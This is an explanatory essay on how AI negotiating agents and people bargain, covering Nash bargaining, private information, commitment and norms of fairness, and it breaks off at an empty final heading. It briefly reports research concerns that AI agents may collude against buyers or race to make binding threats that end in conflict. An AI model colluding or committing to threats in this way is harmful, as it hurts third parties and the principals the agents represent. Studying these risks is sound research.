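# How AI Agents Bargain Without Human Cooperative Norms, and What Outcomes They Reach

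## What counts as a good or bad outcome of a negotiation?

In a negotiation, parties with partly opposed interests try to agree on terms that each prefers to no agreement. People rarely rely on calculation alone. Their expectations about fairness, reciprocity and honesty help them settle on one of the many possible agreements. AI systems now negotiate prices and contracts and, in simulations, the conduct of states. It is an open question whether they share those expectations, and what kind of deals they reach if they don't.

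Most of these systems are language-model agents, which use a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) to make and answer offers without a person approving each one. An agent negotiates for a person or organisation, called its principal. The agent's instructions can be very short. In an auction experiment, *Who Should Know What?* (2026) gave each buyer agent the value of an item, defined its payoff as that value minus the price (zero if it bought nothing), and asked for the bid that would maximise the expected payoff. The payoff formula has no term for fairness or for what the other side gets.

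### One good, one price

Suppose a good costs a seller 40 to supply and a buyer values it at 100. These numbers are the parties' reservation values, the worst price each would accept. At a price of 65, the seller gains 25 and the buyer gains 35. At 90, the seller gains 50 and the buyer gains 10. The gains total 60 in both cases because a higher price gives the seller exactly what it takes from the buyer. This total gain over having no agreement is the surplus, and any price between 40 and 100 gives both sides some of it.

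The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal, which here is a gain of zero for both. Fallbacks are often better than that. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the agents could always trade with an outside market at a stated price if the talks failed, and that price served as their reservation value. If another shop sold the same good for 80, our buyer would refuse to pay this seller more than 80, however much the good was worth to them, and the surplus from this deal would shrink to 40. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any single party can bring about disagreement, because an agreement needs everyone's consent.

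An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though a deal would have benefited both sides. Not every failure to agree is an impasse. If the buyer valued the good at only 30, no price would suit both parties, and walking away would be correct. An agent that agrees to everything would look excellent when a mutually beneficial deal is possible, but would lose money for its principal when none is. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI price negotiators, therefore includes cases with no mutually acceptable price and counts any agreement in them as an error.

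An agreement is Pareto-efficient if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Every price from 40 to 100 is efficient, since any change would make either the buyer or the seller worse off. So when price is the only issue, the parties can waste surplus only by failing to agree or by taking so long that the deal loses value. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an experiment on supply-chain bargaining, measures efficiency both as the share of the surplus that the agents realised and as that share discounted for each round of delay.

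### Equilibria, norms and mistakes

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose the buyer and the seller each secretly write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The auction in *Who Should Know What?* uses the same rule. If both write 70, neither can do better alone, because a buyer who writes 69 loses the deal and one who writes 71 pays more for the same item. The same holds if both write 45 or both write 95. Every price from 40 to 100 supports an equilibrium, and the definition gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

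Cooperative norms help people agree on a price. A cooperative norm is a shared expectation about fair, honest or reciprocal conduct that people follow even when it leaves them somewhat worse off. Two people who both expect an even split will both write 70. A buyer may also turn down a price of 95 as unfair and give up a gain of 5, much as people often reject lopsided offers in the ultimatum game, where one party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

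If the seller writes 100 and the buyer writes 40, they do not trade and both get nothing. Neither can gain by changing only their own number, because the buyer would have to write at least 100 to get the good and the seller would have to write 40 or less to sell it. This is a costly equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium that leaves every negotiator worse off than another feasible outcome would.

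If a seller writes 75 and a buyer writes 65, there is again no trade, but this time either of them could have fixed that by changing their price. The buyer, for example, would have gained 25 by writing 75. The outcome is a mistake in this sense, although a party that cannot see the other's price may make it without reasoning badly. An observer who sees only that there was no deal cannot tell the two cases apart, but the difference affects which remedy would work. Better prediction of the seller's price would help the buyer who wrote 65, but not the buyer who wrote 40, who had already correctly expected the seller to write 100.

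### A second issue

Real contracts cover more than price. Suppose that delivery normally takes a month, and that delivery within a week is worth an extra 20 to the buyer and costs the seller an extra 5. If they haggle only over price and settle on 70 with slow delivery, each gains 30. If they had agreed on fast delivery at 80, the seller would have gained 35 and the buyer 40. The first deal benefits both parties but falls 15 short of the 75 they could have gained together.

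| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Price 70, slow delivery | 30 | 30 | 60 | No |
| Price 95, slow delivery | 55 | 5 | 60 | No |
| Price 80, fast delivery | 35 | 40 | 75 | Yes |
| Price 115, fast delivery | 70 | 5 | 75 | Yes |

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically that price can only redistribute surplus, because it cancels out when the two parties' gains are added together. Terms that the parties value differently can create surplus. To find such terms, each side has to learn something about what the other cares about, but they can reach a deal without doing so.

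### The Nash bargaining solution

Many different agreements can be Pareto efficient. With fast delivery, for example, a price of 80 and a price of 115 both qualify. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets out four conditions that single out one agreement. First, no other feasible agreement should be better for both parties. Second, if the situation is symmetric, the parties should gain equally. Third, the units used to measure each party's satisfaction should not affect the result. Fourth, removing options that the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

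When price is the only issue, the product of the two sides' gains is (p − 40)(100 − p). Its derivative, 140 − 2p, is zero at p = 70, where each side gains 30 and the product is 900. At a price of 90, the product is only 50 × 10 = 500. If the deal includes fast delivery, the product becomes (p − 45)(120 − p), which peaks at a price of 82.5, where each side gains 37.5. The solution also depends on the parties' fallbacks. If price is again the only issue but the buyer can get the good elsewhere for 80, the parties maximise (p − 40)(80 − p) and the price falls to 60.

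The gains are equal in these cases because the example measures satisfaction in money, and Nash notes that each bargainer then gets the same money profit. This equality does not hold in general. In Kıbrıs's example of a tariff negotiation, one party becomes more averse to risk, and the Nash solution moves from a rate of one half to one third, in favour of the other party. Because the solution depends on the parties' attitudes to risk as well as on symmetry, it would be wrong to treat it as a definition of fairness.

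Nash offered the solution as a description of what bargainers would do if they were highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Kıbrıs also gives a second reading, in which the solution is what an arbitrator might recommend. The second reading is safer for AI agents. In most experiments the agents do not know each other's reservation values, and models differ a lot in skill, so there is little reason to predict a price of 70. The solution is still useful as a standard. A sale at 90 is a good deal for the seller but far from what an even-handed arbitrator would have proposed. Liu and colleagues use a version of the solution in their scoring. They multiply the buyer's share of the maximum surplus by the seller's share and then by four, which gives 1 for a price of 70 in the one-issue example and about 0.56 for a price of 90.

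### Four measures that can disagree

Experiments on AI negotiators report results under many names, but most of them come down to four quantities.

- The agreement rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal. It is informative only for negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides.
- The share of surplus captured is one party's gain divided by the surplus. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) computes it for the buyer as the buyer's value minus the price, over the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. At a price of 70 that is 30/60, or one half.
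- Pareto efficiency concerns the total. *PieArena* (2026) tracks the "total pie", the joint gain over the parties' outside options, separately from how they divide it.
- Equality of the split compares the two parties' gains with each other.

Zhang and colleagues show how misleading the agreement rate can be. They ran 13 language models through 1,800 simulated price negotiations each, against a programmed counterpart whose reservation value the researchers knew. Every model except the small GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in more than 93% of the negotiations where one was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate, 99.9%, and captured 52% of the surplus on average. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed slightly less often, at 99.3%, but captured 69%. A failed negotiation yields nothing, so the average share captured equals the agreement rate times the share captured in completed deals. A model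 can therefore have a low average because it closes few deals or because it captures little in the deals it closes. GPT-4o-mini averaged only 19% for both reasons, closing 52% of the possible deals and capturing 36% of the surplus in those.

A high share of the surplus is good for the principal but doesn't show whether the outcome is good overall. In a negotiation over price alone, one side can get more only if the other gets less, so Claude's 69% left the counterpart with about 30%.

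The tests by Liu and colleagues involve several terms at once, such as rent, lease length and delivery speed, so agents can reach an agreement and still waste surplus. Across 160 tasks, with the same model playing both buyer and seller, the five models ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of cases, but the contracts they signed left 33% to 43% of the maximum joint surplus unrealised. At most 8.9% of any model's agreements were both close to efficient and reasonably even, though a 70–30 split of the full surplus would have counted as even enough. Efficient contracts were not always even. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got close to an efficient contract in 21.2% of its agreements and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but many of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided, so both models reached contracts that were efficient and even at almost the same rate, a little over 8%.

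### Where the concern about AI agents comes from

Concern about how AI systems would bargain with each other predates these experiments. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) argued that losses from inefficient bargaining could grow massively as the parties become more capable. Clifton was writing about AI powerful enough to transform society, and about failures such as war and carried-out threats, which are far more serious than a bad price for a used car. Drawing on work on the causes of war, Clifton traces such failures mainly to private information and the difficulty of making believable commitments, both of which can lead even rational parties without malice to these outcomes.

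Later that year, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed the study of cooperation as a field of AI research. Many of AI's best-known successes had been in games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to agree on. Most real situations mix common and conflicting interests. In human groups, norms act as informal institutions that support cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues suggested that machines dealing only with other machines might arrive at solutions, "both good and bad", that differ from those of human communities, but they had no evidence yet about which to expect.

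They also distinguished this problem from getting an AI system to do what its principal wants. Even if one agent is perfectly loyal to the seller and the other to the buyer, they still have to agree on a price between 40 and 100, and their loyalty doesn't determine what that price should be.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorted the ways in which groups of AI agents can fail into three types:

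- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. Two agents working for one buyer might each leave the order to the other, so that nobody places it.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. The definition is deliberately broad and covers any outcome that is not Pareto-efficient, so it takes in wars, impasses and also the friendly sale at 70 with slow delivery.
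- Collusion is cooperation that others have reason not to want, as when two competing sellers both hold out for 95 at the buyer's expense.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, which stems from incompetence, from conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But they think conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are better at achieving their goals.

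## How can negotiators who each act in their own interest all end up worse off?

Two agents that are good at achieving their goals can still waste a good part of a surplus, even if neither makes a mistake. They may have too many possible agreements to choose from, or know things they have reason to hide. Each may try to commit to a position before the other does, or they may have no way to enforce promises. Economists and political scientists worked out these mechanisms for people, firms and states, mostly decades before language models existed.

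### Too many equilibria

Suppose two parties have 100 to divide. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both parties get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Nash introduced this demand game in 1953. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form a Nash equilibrium, just as any matching prices from 40 to 100 did in the sale of a single good.

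To see how this abundance causes trouble, suppose each party asks for either 40 or 60. The table lists the first party's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second party asks for 40 | Second party asks for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| First party asks for 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| First party asks for 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one party asks for 60 and the other for 40. Each party would prefer to get the 60, but if nothing distinguishes them, neither has grounds to expect it. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If the other party asks for 60 with probability q, asking for 60 brings 60(1 − q) on average, while asking for 40 always brings 40. A party is willing to randomise only if the two choices are equally good, so 60(1 − q) = 40 and q = 1/3. One time in nine, both ask for 60 and the talks fail. Four times in nine, both ask for 40 and leave 20 unclaimed. Each party gets 40 on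 average, although an even split would have given each 50.

This equilibrium remains even if the rules permit any demand from 0 to 100, including 50. A party that switched to 50 on its own would get it only when the other asked for 40, which happens two times in three, so it would average about 33. Greedier demands make the outcome worse. If the parties randomise between 10 and 90, each asks for 90 with probability 8/9, so the talks fail 79% of the time and each party expects only 10.

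Real haggling can involve a series of offers rather than a single exchange of sealed demands, and this could change the outcome. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks the value of the deal. If both know all the relevant facts, the model has only one equilibrium in which no one relies on empty threats, and the parties agree at once. If each round of delay shrinks the value by 10%, the party that moves first gets about 53 of the 100 and the other gets 47. In the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) calls this uniqueness "fragile" and argues that unstructured bargaining is closer to the demand game. If delay before a deadline barely shrinks the value, the outcome depends on the lowest share each side would accept by then, and those two shares act like demands.

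Laboratory experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators, reviewed by Crawford, give some support to this view. Pairs of people divided 100 lottery tickets between them. They could send each other messages and knew what divisions were possible, yet between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, depending on the set-up. Failures were most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one idea of an equal split, or when it was not public who knew what. In a typical pair, each ticket gave one person a 1% chance of winning $20 and the other a 1% chance of winning $5. They could split the tickets equally, with 50 each, or equalize their expected winnings by giving 20 tickets to the first person and 80 to the second.

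Roth suggested treating such a case as a demand game with just those two divisions. With these prizes, the random equilibrium has the $5 person holding out for 80 tickets with probability 3/5 and the $20 person holding out for 50 with probability 3/8. Both hold out, and so fail to agree, 22.5% of the time. Crawford reports that Roth's predictions came close to the observed rates, but that a later and more comprehensive experiment raised difficulties for the model. The experiments still show that well-informed people who want a deal can fail to reach one.

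### Private information

In the demand game, both parties know there is 100 to share. A buyer and a seller often know only their own reservation values, so they can't be sure there is anything to share. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed this case in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), with both sides submitting sealed prices. Suppose the buyer and seller trade by the same midpoint rule as before, and the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

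A buyer who bids v makes no profit when the seller asks the same price, and pays more than necessary when the seller asks less. Raising a bid slightly wins a few more deals, but it also adds half of the increase to the price of every deal that would have happened anyway. In equilibrium the seller's asking prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, so these two effects balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, where b is the buyer's bid. This gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. By the same reasoning, the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

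The buyer's bid reaches the seller's price only if the good is worth at least 1/4 more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Suppose it is worth 0.6 to the buyer and costs the seller 0.4. The buyer bids about 0.48 and the seller asks about 0.52, so they don't trade and miss out on a joint gain of 0.2, even though neither made an error given what they knew.

In equilibrium, the buyer and seller lose an average of 16% of the possible gains from trade. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost half the time, and then by 1/3 on average, so making every worthwhile trade would produce an expected gain of 1/6. In equilibrium they trade with probability 9/32, and their combined gain averages 1/2 when they do, so the expected gain is 9/64, or 84% of what was possible. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but the lost gain is smaller because these are the trades with the least to gain.

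It would be natural to blame the sealed bids. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other procedure would fully solve the problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible good. Each party knows their own valuation and regards the other's as an independent random draw from a continuous range. If the two ranges overlap, no procedure can have all of the following properties:

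- The parties follow equilibrium strategies, so neither could gain by behaving differently.
- Each expects at least as much from taking part as from staying away.
- No outsider puts in money.
- They trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and never otherwise.

The theorem covers every set of bargaining rules, including open-ended conversation. Any equilibrium of a bargaining game can be reproduced by a mediator who asks both parties for their valuations and then makes the moves each would have made. Lying to this mediator would amount to playing a worse strategy in the original game, so neither party gains by it. The proof therefore only needs to consider procedures in which the parties report honestly to a mediator.

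Such a procedure falls short because removing both sides' reasons to lie would take more money than the trade produces. A buyer who pays only the seller's cost, c, has no reason to understate v, and a seller who receives the buyer's full value, v, has no reason to overstate c. Each of them then gains v − c, but the trade produces v − c only once, so an outsider would have to supply the rest. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the smallest sufficient subsidy averages 1/6, as much as the entire expected gain from trade.

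They also show that without a subsidy, no equilibrium of any procedure beats the 84% in this uniform case. A broker who sets the rules to maximise its own profit can make matters worse. It would allow a trade only if v exceeded c by at least 1/2, and those trades would realise half of the possible gains.

The theorem's conditions matter. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that each extra dollar adds the same satisfaction, and finds that efficient trade is sometimes possible. A later version of the paper also cites many studies in which the inefficiency fades as the number of buyers and sellers grows. People who can talk before they bid often do better than the theoretical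 benchmark.

Honesty could in principle recover the whole loss, because two parties who wrote down their true valuations would make every worthwhile trade. They would also share the gains equally on average. But mutual honesty is not an equilibrium, because a buyer facing an honest seller does best by bidding only two-thirds of v. The table gives the average results in the uniform case.

| Behaviour | Buyer's share of possible gains | Seller's share | Lost |
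|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Seller honest, buyer bids 2v/3 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Both shade their prices, in equilibrium | 42% | 42% | 16% |

Both negotiators would prefer mutual honesty to the equilibrium, but if only the seller is honest, the seller gets about half as much as in the equilibrium.

### Commitment

Bargainers can also lose a surplus by trying to gain an advantage over each other before the talks begin. At any price between the parties' reservation values, at least one of them would concede further to save the deal, and both know it. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", so a party that visibly can't concede has an advantage.

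Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't pay more" is not convincing, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave the buyer worse off than walking away, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the seller knows about the bet, and the seller could still offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it.

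Schelling observed that bargaining agents can serve the same purpose. If a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the agent's lack of discretion is an advantage. This would also be true of an AI agent with a fixed limit in its instructions, as long as the other side could verify the limit, for instance by reading the agent's code.

This is dangerous because both sides can do it. Schelling imagined two parties who bargain by post, each able to make an offer binding by signing it. If their letters cross, they may have bound themselves to incompatible demands, and there is no sale.

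Crawford modelled this danger formally in 1982. Each party makes a demand, and if the demands clash, each learns privately how much it would lose by backing down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that disagreement can occur in this model, and that when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement. This may seem backwards, since one might expect the greatest danger when the parties are most likely to lose a lot by backing down.

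In an example simpler than Crawford's model, two parties will split 100 evenly unless one of them commits to a demand of 80. Each can try to commit at no cost, and each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. If only one succeeds, the other party settles for 20. If both succeed, they reach no deal.

Trying raises a party's expected payoff from 50 to 65 if the other party doesn't try, and from 35 to 37.5 if the other does. Each is therefore better off trying whatever the other does. When both try, the talks fail a quarter of the time, and each party expects 37.5 instead of the 50 it could have had if neither tried. If attempts succeeded more than 60% of the time, the risk of impasse would be large enough that a party expecting the other to try would do better to hold back. The two could then avoid an impasse, but the deal would be lopsided.

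Some models of commitment predict better outcomes. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) assumes that conceding is costly and that the cost depends on what the parties have demanded. Bargainers who are familiar with each other, as the model defines familiarity, agree immediately.

If the first visible commitment wins, each party has a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this idea to advanced AI systems that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such a system would give in to a credible commitment, even one made unfairly, because refusing would leave it worse off. So each system benefits from committing before it learns about the other's commitments, and perhaps before it has thought carefully about its own. Kokotajlo imagines two systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any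 demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses a different standard of fairness. When they meet much later, their commitments force them into a war that neither wanted.

One possible response to a demand that seems unfair is to accept it only some of the time. Suppose one party thinks an even split of 100 is fair, and the other demands 60. If the first party accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the other can expect slightly less than 50 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding 60. When two parties sincerely disagree about fairness by this much, they lose about one deal in six but avoid all-out conflict. It is unclear how well this rule would work outside such simple games.

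*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that a system could refuse to model its counterpart until it had chosen its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the approach might keep a small clash of commitments from escalating into disaster. These arguments are all conceptual and aren't evidence about existing systems. Kokotajlo accepts that in most ordinary circumstances concern for reputation outweighs the pressure to race.

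### Promises that nobody can enforce

An agreement is of little use if the parties then break it. Suppose a buyer and a supplier agree to exchange money and goods at the same time, and no court will enforce the deal. If both keep their word, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 5 and the other gets 0. Each gains more by cheating whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps their word and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. In a single exchange of this kind, known as the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to cheat, so each ends up with 1 when they could have had 3.

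Repeating the exchange can change the result. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each party puts on the next round relative to the current one. It may be low because a party is impatient or because the relationship is likely to end. Suppose each keeps its word until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. Keeping one's word for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping one's word is at least as good when

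3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, honest trade is worth 30 and cheating only 14. At δ = 0.3, cheating is worth about 5.4 and honest trade about 4.3, so this way of sustaining cooperation fails. It also fails if both parties know which round is last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first.

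Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the other party always cheats, keeping one's word brings 0 a round and cheating brings 1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to always cheat, whatever the value of δ. At δ = 0.9, each party then gets 10, a third of what they could have had by cooperating. As in the demand game, there are several equilibria, and the parties can't tell from self-interest alone which one to expect.

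### Why rational states fight

War involves several of these problems, and Clifton's worries about advanced AI drew on research into why wars happen. Wars are puzzling because they are costly, so both sides should prefer a settlement that gives them what they expect to get by fighting, without the destruction. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two parties who are dividing $100. They can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, the costs of war mean that there is a range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting, provided that neither is fond of gambling and they can divide what is at stake.

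The parties may fail to see the range if they disagree about who would win. If each feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from private information. Sharing that information may not resolve the disagreement, because a state that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate its strength, and its rivals therefore have reason to doubt what it says. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians underestimated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct this by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia would not have believed it, and explaining its war plans would have made them less likely to work.

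States may also fail to settle because they can't bind themselves to keep a bargain, so neither can trust the other. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The term can mislead, because the commitment these states lack is to keep a promise, whereas Schelling's buyer gains by being bound to refuse. Fearon compares the states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition doesn't help them, since the victim of a betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate.

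A large advantage for whoever attacks first has a similar effect. Suppose that in the $100 example the attacker wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $75 − $20 = $55. Each side needs at least that much to accept peace, but there is only $100 to divide. If the attacker won only 65% of the time, an attack would be worth $45, and any split that gave each side at least $45 would still hold. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself, and notes that European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. A first-strike advantage is more likely to narrow the range of stable settlements, which makes other problems harder to overcome.

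The same inability to make binding promises can lead a declining state to attack a rising one. Suppose two states divide 100 every year and value each year at 0.9 times the year before, so that all the years together are worth 1,000. The declining state would win a war today with probability 70%, but only 30% from next year on. A war costs it 100 once, and the winner takes everything from then on. Fighting now is therefore worth 700 − 100 = 600 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will offer it just enough to prevent a war, which is 20 a year from next year on. Even if it received the whole 100 this year, peace would be worth only 100 + 180 = 280. Both states would prefer a permanent split of 65 to 35 in the declining state's favour, which would be worth 650 to the declining state and 350 to the rising one, which expects less than 300 from a war now. But nothing would hold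 the rising state to this split once it had grown stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the terms of a future peace, even if it doesn't expect a future attack.

Fearon also considers the explanation that some things can't be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. This explanation is logically sound but less convincing, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on another issue.

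### What norms would have to do

A shared idea of the right split would solve the demand game, as it did for the two people who both wrote 70. Even purely selfish agents could use such a norm, because an agent loses nothing by following it if it expects the other to do the same. But if two agents have different ideas of fairness and each holds out for its own, they could do worse than two agents with no idea of fairness.

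Trust can work in a similar way in a long relationship. When δ is above 1/2, an agent that expects its partner to keep its word until betrayed has a selfish reason to keep its own word too. In a single exchange, or between Fearon's gunslingers, an agent has no such reason, so trust is justified only if the other party would keep its word against its own interest.

Honesty about reservation values and restraint in making commitments require more than matching expectations. A buyer who knows that the seller will be honest gains by underbidding. In the commitment example, a party that knows the other will hold back gains 15 by trying to commit. Such norms hold up only if the parties are willing to forgo these gains or expect to be penalised for taking them, for example through a damaged reputation. An agent that maximises its own payoff in a one-off deal would do neither.

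## How do norms change the way people bargain?

The ultimatum game is a simple test of how far people depart from self-interest in a one-off deal. One person, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or refuse the division, and if they refuse, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer the smallest positive amount possible. Two selfish people would therefore always reach a deal, and the proposer would keep nearly all the money.

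### What people offer and refuse

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first such experiment, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Lecture slides by the economist Falk give the results for 21 pairs. The average offer was 37% of the sum, and seven proposers offered half. When people played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

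Later experiments produced similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders refused 16% of offers. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% were below 20%.

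Larger sums change proposers' behaviour only a little. In one Indonesian experiment the sum was worth three months' income to the participants, and 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50% of it. Responders react more strongly, refusing less often as the stakes rise, so there seems to be a limit to how much money people will give up to turn down an unfair deal. In an experiment in India with sums of up to 40 weeks' wages, refusals came close to zero, though instructions that described the game in purely monetary terms may have contributed.

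Fairness may also matter less in ordinary haggling than in the game. Both players in the game know exactly how much there is to share, and fairness seems to matter more when both sides know this.

### Differences between societies

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that 21 people in the Peruvian Amazon, each with $160 to divide, offered an average of only 26%. In an experiment in Japan, 11 proposers offered an average of 51%. Both samples were tiny, but Henrich and colleagues later ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and again found large differences. In societies with a strong culture of gift-giving, proposers were more likely to make high offers and responders were more likely to refuse them, even though the players were anonymous. The researchers suggested that this had to do with how giving and receiving affect a person's status in those societies. In other places, people expected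 low offers and accepted them. No society's behavior matched the selfish prediction.

Differences between industrialised countries are harder to interpret. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. Oosterbeek and colleagues point out that such studies usually cover one city per country, so the gap between two countries may be no larger than the gap between two cities in the same country. In their analysis, responders' behaviour differed between regions but proposers' did not, and measures of national culture explained almost none of the difference. However, Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, found that a country's level of individualism predicts behaviour in a set of economic experiments, including the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

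### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them most when they are the ones who are behind. Economists call this inequity aversion. If a person receives x and the other party receives y, the person's satisfaction is

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0).

Here a is the weight on being behind and b is the weight on being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than a. A purely selfish person has a = b = 0.

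Suppose a proposer offers a share s of the total, and s is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder ends up behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − a(1 − 2s) to the responder. Refusing leaves both with nothing, which is equal and worth 0. The responder therefore accepts only if

s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which simplifies to s ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

A responder with a = 1 has a threshold of one third. An offer of 30 out of 100 would give the proposer 40 more than the responder, so the deal would be worth 30 − 40 = −10 to the responder. An offer of 40 leaves a gap of 20, so it is worth 40 − 20 = 20. The threshold rises with a but never reaches one half, so no responder in this model refuses an equal split.

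These refusals change what a selfish proposer should do. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of responders have a = 0, 30% have a = 0.5, 30% have a = 1 and 10% have a = 4. The proposer knows these proportions but can't tell which type they face. The table shows what each offer would earn on average.

| Offer out of 100 | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | 30 |
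| 25 | 60% | 45 |
| 33.3 | 90% | 60 |
| 44.4 | 100% | 55.6 |

Even a proposer who doesn't care about fairness does best by offering one third, and one who does care may offer more. Each unit the proposer gives up narrows the gap between their shares by two, so a proposer whose b is above one half prefers to share equally.

Fehr and Schmidt chose their proportions to match ultimatum experiments, so fitting those experiments is a weak test, and the fit is only partial. With the proportions they assume for proposers, the average offer would be 43%, close to the measured 40%. But responders would refuse only 3% of offers, while Oosterbeek and colleagues report 16%. Either real proposers often misjudge what responders will accept, or refusals depend on something besides the amounts.

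A better test is whether the same preferences explain other games. In an experiment that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers made competing offers to one responder, who could accept the highest. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything. Inequity-averse proposers would behave this way too, because a proposer who refuses to outbid the others can't make the outcome equal when somebody else will win. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that fairness loses its influence in a market when no competitor can block an unequal deal. It regains influence when someone can punish. In common-fund experiments, 73% of people contributed nothing in the final round, but when people could pay to punish those who held back, about 80% contributed everything.

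### How talking makes trade more efficient

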